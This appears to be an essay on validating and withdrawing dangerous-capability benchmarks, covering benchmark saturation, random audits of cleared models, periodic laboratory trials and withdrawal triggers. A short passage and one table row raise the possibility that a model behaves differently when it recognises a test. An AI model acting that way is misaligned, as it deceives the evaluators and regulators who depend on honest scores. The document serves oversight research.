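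A benchmark can stop predicting the results of the target evaluation when a new kind of model appears. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that ChatGPT Agent, the only system in the comparison that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system had solved. Its score partly reflected an ability to find and adapt published results. Similarly, a virology benchmark validated on models that answer from memory may not predict how much a model helps novices if it can search or watch them work. It is a warning sign when a new model solves hard questions but fails easy ones, because its total score may not mean the same thing as an older model's.

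Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that claims about such behaviour need to specify the conditions and scoring precisely, so finding no difference between tests and ordinary use in one set-up is weak evidence that there is none in others. If there is a difference, a low benchmark score is inconclusive.

### How long recent benchmarks lasted

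When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its research-level problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5.2 Pro raised the record from 19% to 31%. GPT-5.4 Pro then raised it to 38%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026.

That last score comes from a corrected set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* states that Epoch AI corrected 12 problems in June 2026 and removed seven of the original 50. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 62% on the original set. Part of the final jump may therefore come from the corrections.

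By one measure, ARC-AGI-3 lasted an even shorter time. It came out in March 2026, and *GPT-6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) reported a score of 99.9% on 3 September, although the score with the standard harness was much lower.

Researchers use both benchmarks to track progress, not to replace a trial. A benchmark used to rule out danger can stop being useful sooner, because it no longer rules out danger for models that score above its threshold. If Tier 4 had been used this way with a threshold of 30%, it would have stopped being useful for the strongest models when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 31%. Experts took about three years to agree on the OECD's guideline for skin allergy tests, so a benchmark that went through a similar process could become obsolete before anyone accepted it.

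Writing harder questions keeps a benchmark usable for longer but can make it useless for ruling out danger. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) uses 68 mathematical problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026, so no solutions could leak. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on it. A virology benchmark that difficult would give low scores to almost every model, including some that could help a novice a great deal.

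### Failures that nobody observes

Once a benchmark decides which cases skip the full evaluation, nobody learns how those cases would have turned out. If a developer sends only high-scoring models to a laboratory trial, it can discover false alarms but not dangerous models that scored low.

Schultzberg analyses the same problem for the company with the support agent, which A/B tests only changes that fall between its two thresholds. If large gains stop helping customers, the results of those tests may look much as they did before. Schultzberg proves that the results are compatible with any failure rate among the untested releases, from 0% to 100%.

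He also simulated a company that started making changes that raised the score without helping customers. The company released about 19 of every 150 changes without an A/B test. The rule was supposed to keep the share of these untested changes that failed to help customers below 10%, but the share was 31%, or about six changes per period, after the company started making such changes. A statistical monitor on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations.

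The remedy is for the company to audit a random sample of the cleared cases by putting them through the full evaluation. When the simulated company audited 40% of its untested releases, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically three or four periods after it began. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per simulation. These audits don't delay a release, because the company can withhold the change from a few customers and compare them with the rest.

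Audited cases have to be chosen at random because staff might otherwise pick the ones they feel most confident about. Auditing only cases near the threshold would probably find more errors, but it wouldn't show how common errors are among all cleared cases.

If a share *w* of the cleared cases are wrong, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *w*)^*n*

When *w* is 10%, 29 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one dangerous model. The table also shows how many audits are needed if the full evaluation misses a fifth of the dangerous models, a miss rate researchers often accept when they plan a trial.

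| Share of cleared models that are dangerous | Audits if the trial never errs | Audits if the trial misses one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 18 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 74 |
| 2% | 149 | 186 |

The virology trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If 10% of cleared models had an effect that large, it would take 82 such trials to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

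### Auditing a few models a year

A company that tests hundreds of product changes can run this many audits, but a frontier developer may release only a few models a year. Suppose it clears six models in a year and puts three of them through a laboratory trial. If 10% of cleared models are dangerous, it has a 27% chance of finding at least one in the first year. Reaching 29 audits would take almost ten years, and by then the early results would describe obsolete models.

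Developers could pool their audits, assuming the benchmark fails about equally often for each of them. But if ten developers each cleared three models a year, they would have to send 29 of those 30 models to trial to complete 29 audits within a year, and the benchmark would save them almost nothing.

With so few models, a developer can learn more by comparing the size of each result with a prediction. Before a trial, it might use the benchmark to predict that 7% of novices will succeed with a cleared model's help, or about five in a group of 75. If 15 succeed, the prediction is almost certainly wrong, because a result that high would occur in fewer than one in 1,000 trials if the prediction were right. A single trial can therefore reveal a large failure of the benchmark, though not a small one.

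Between trials, cheaper checks on randomly selected cleared models could find some causes of failure. For example, an outside team could repeat the elicitation, or virologists could grade answers to novices' own questions.

### Trials twice a year

METR proposes running laboratory trials about twice a year and using benchmarks in between, which suits these small numbers. Righetti, who wrote the February 2026 post and helped run the virology trial, suggests testing several models in each trial. Companies could fund the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them. Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise such a trial, a bigger obstacle than money.

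If each trial gave three models to separate groups of novices, researchers would get six pairs of benchmark and trial results a year. Collecting the 15 or so pairs in the earlier best-case calculation would then take two and a half years instead of more than seven. But each trial would need enough people, because splitting 75 among three models leaves 25 for each, and at a 5% success rate only about one person per group would complete the work.

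The proposal applies only to releases that developers can meaningfully reverse. Righetti thinks a few months of higher risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can then tighten its safeguards. The company should prepare those safeguards in advance, because filters for dangerous biology requests probably take months to develop. Righetti accepts that the proposal also fails if the stakes between trials are intolerably high or the next trial is too far away.

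If trials start every six months and take three months to produce results, a model released just after one starts will wait nine months for its results. Righetti also suggests a continuous trial that recruits new participants as new models appear. This would shorten the wait but spread the participants over even more models. Tightening safeguards is also only a partial reversal, since users keep any instructions the model has already given them.

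Developers can't recall open-weight models, so the trial would have to come before the weights are released. The developer could offer the model on its own servers until the trial is over, then publish the weights if the result is reassuring. Participants would need to use a version fine-tuned to remove its safeguards and make it better at biology, as an attacker might do. Open-weight developers can reasonably object that competitors may overtake the model in nine months. This objection is strong for a small model that scores far below the threshold, but weak for a model close to it.

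### When to revalidate or withdraw a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers have little incentive to give up a benchmark that makes their models look good, and therefore want public bodies to be able to withdraw benchmarks too. Developers also have little incentive to give up a benchmark that lets them skip an expensive trial. In the EU, the AI Office could publish a list of withdrawn benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, with its reasons, a timetable, any replacements and advice on interpreting old results. Benchmark developers could appeal.

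Evaluators can withdraw part of a benchmark instead of all of it. They can replace leaked questions or correct the answer key, then publish the revised benchmark under a new version number so that nobody confuses old and new scores. Ulurmak and Kurban suggest combining a stable core of questions, to keep results comparable over time, with new ones that developers haven't seen. Repairs are less practical when most of the benchmark is faulty. San Joaquin and colleagues cite a study that found errors in 57% of the questions it examined in the virology part of MMLU. If the benchmark depends on an assumption that no longer holds, correcting individual questions won't help, and evaluators should withdraw all of it.

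San Joaquin and colleagues don't set numerical thresholds for withdrawal. The table gives example thresholds for a virology benchmark used to decide which models skip a laboratory trial. The developer and the regulator should agree on the triggers before anyone relies on the benchmark.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A model scores at least 10 points lower on new questions than on old ones of similar difficulty | Replace the old questions and rescore recent models |
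| A random check finds errors in more than 5% of the questions | Correct them, rescore recent models, and treat scores near the threshold as inconclusive until then |
| Three new frontier models in a row score above the threshold | Stop using the benchmark for frontier models, but keep it for much weaker ones |
| A model has a tool or form of training that no model in the validation study had | Send it to trial whatever its score |
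| A model does clearly better on tasks that resemble ordinary use than on obvious tests | Treat its low score as inconclusive |
| A trial shows that a cleared model gives novices substantial help | Stop clearing models until researchers have found the cause and revalidated the benchmark |
| Six months pass without a new trial | Let the acceptance lapse |

If a trial shows that the benchmark cleared a dangerous model, the developer should recheck every other model cleared since the last satisfactory trial, starting with those still in use. To do this, it must keep a record of each model's score and the benchmark version and harness used. If it has published a model's weights, it can only warn the regulator and the model's users.
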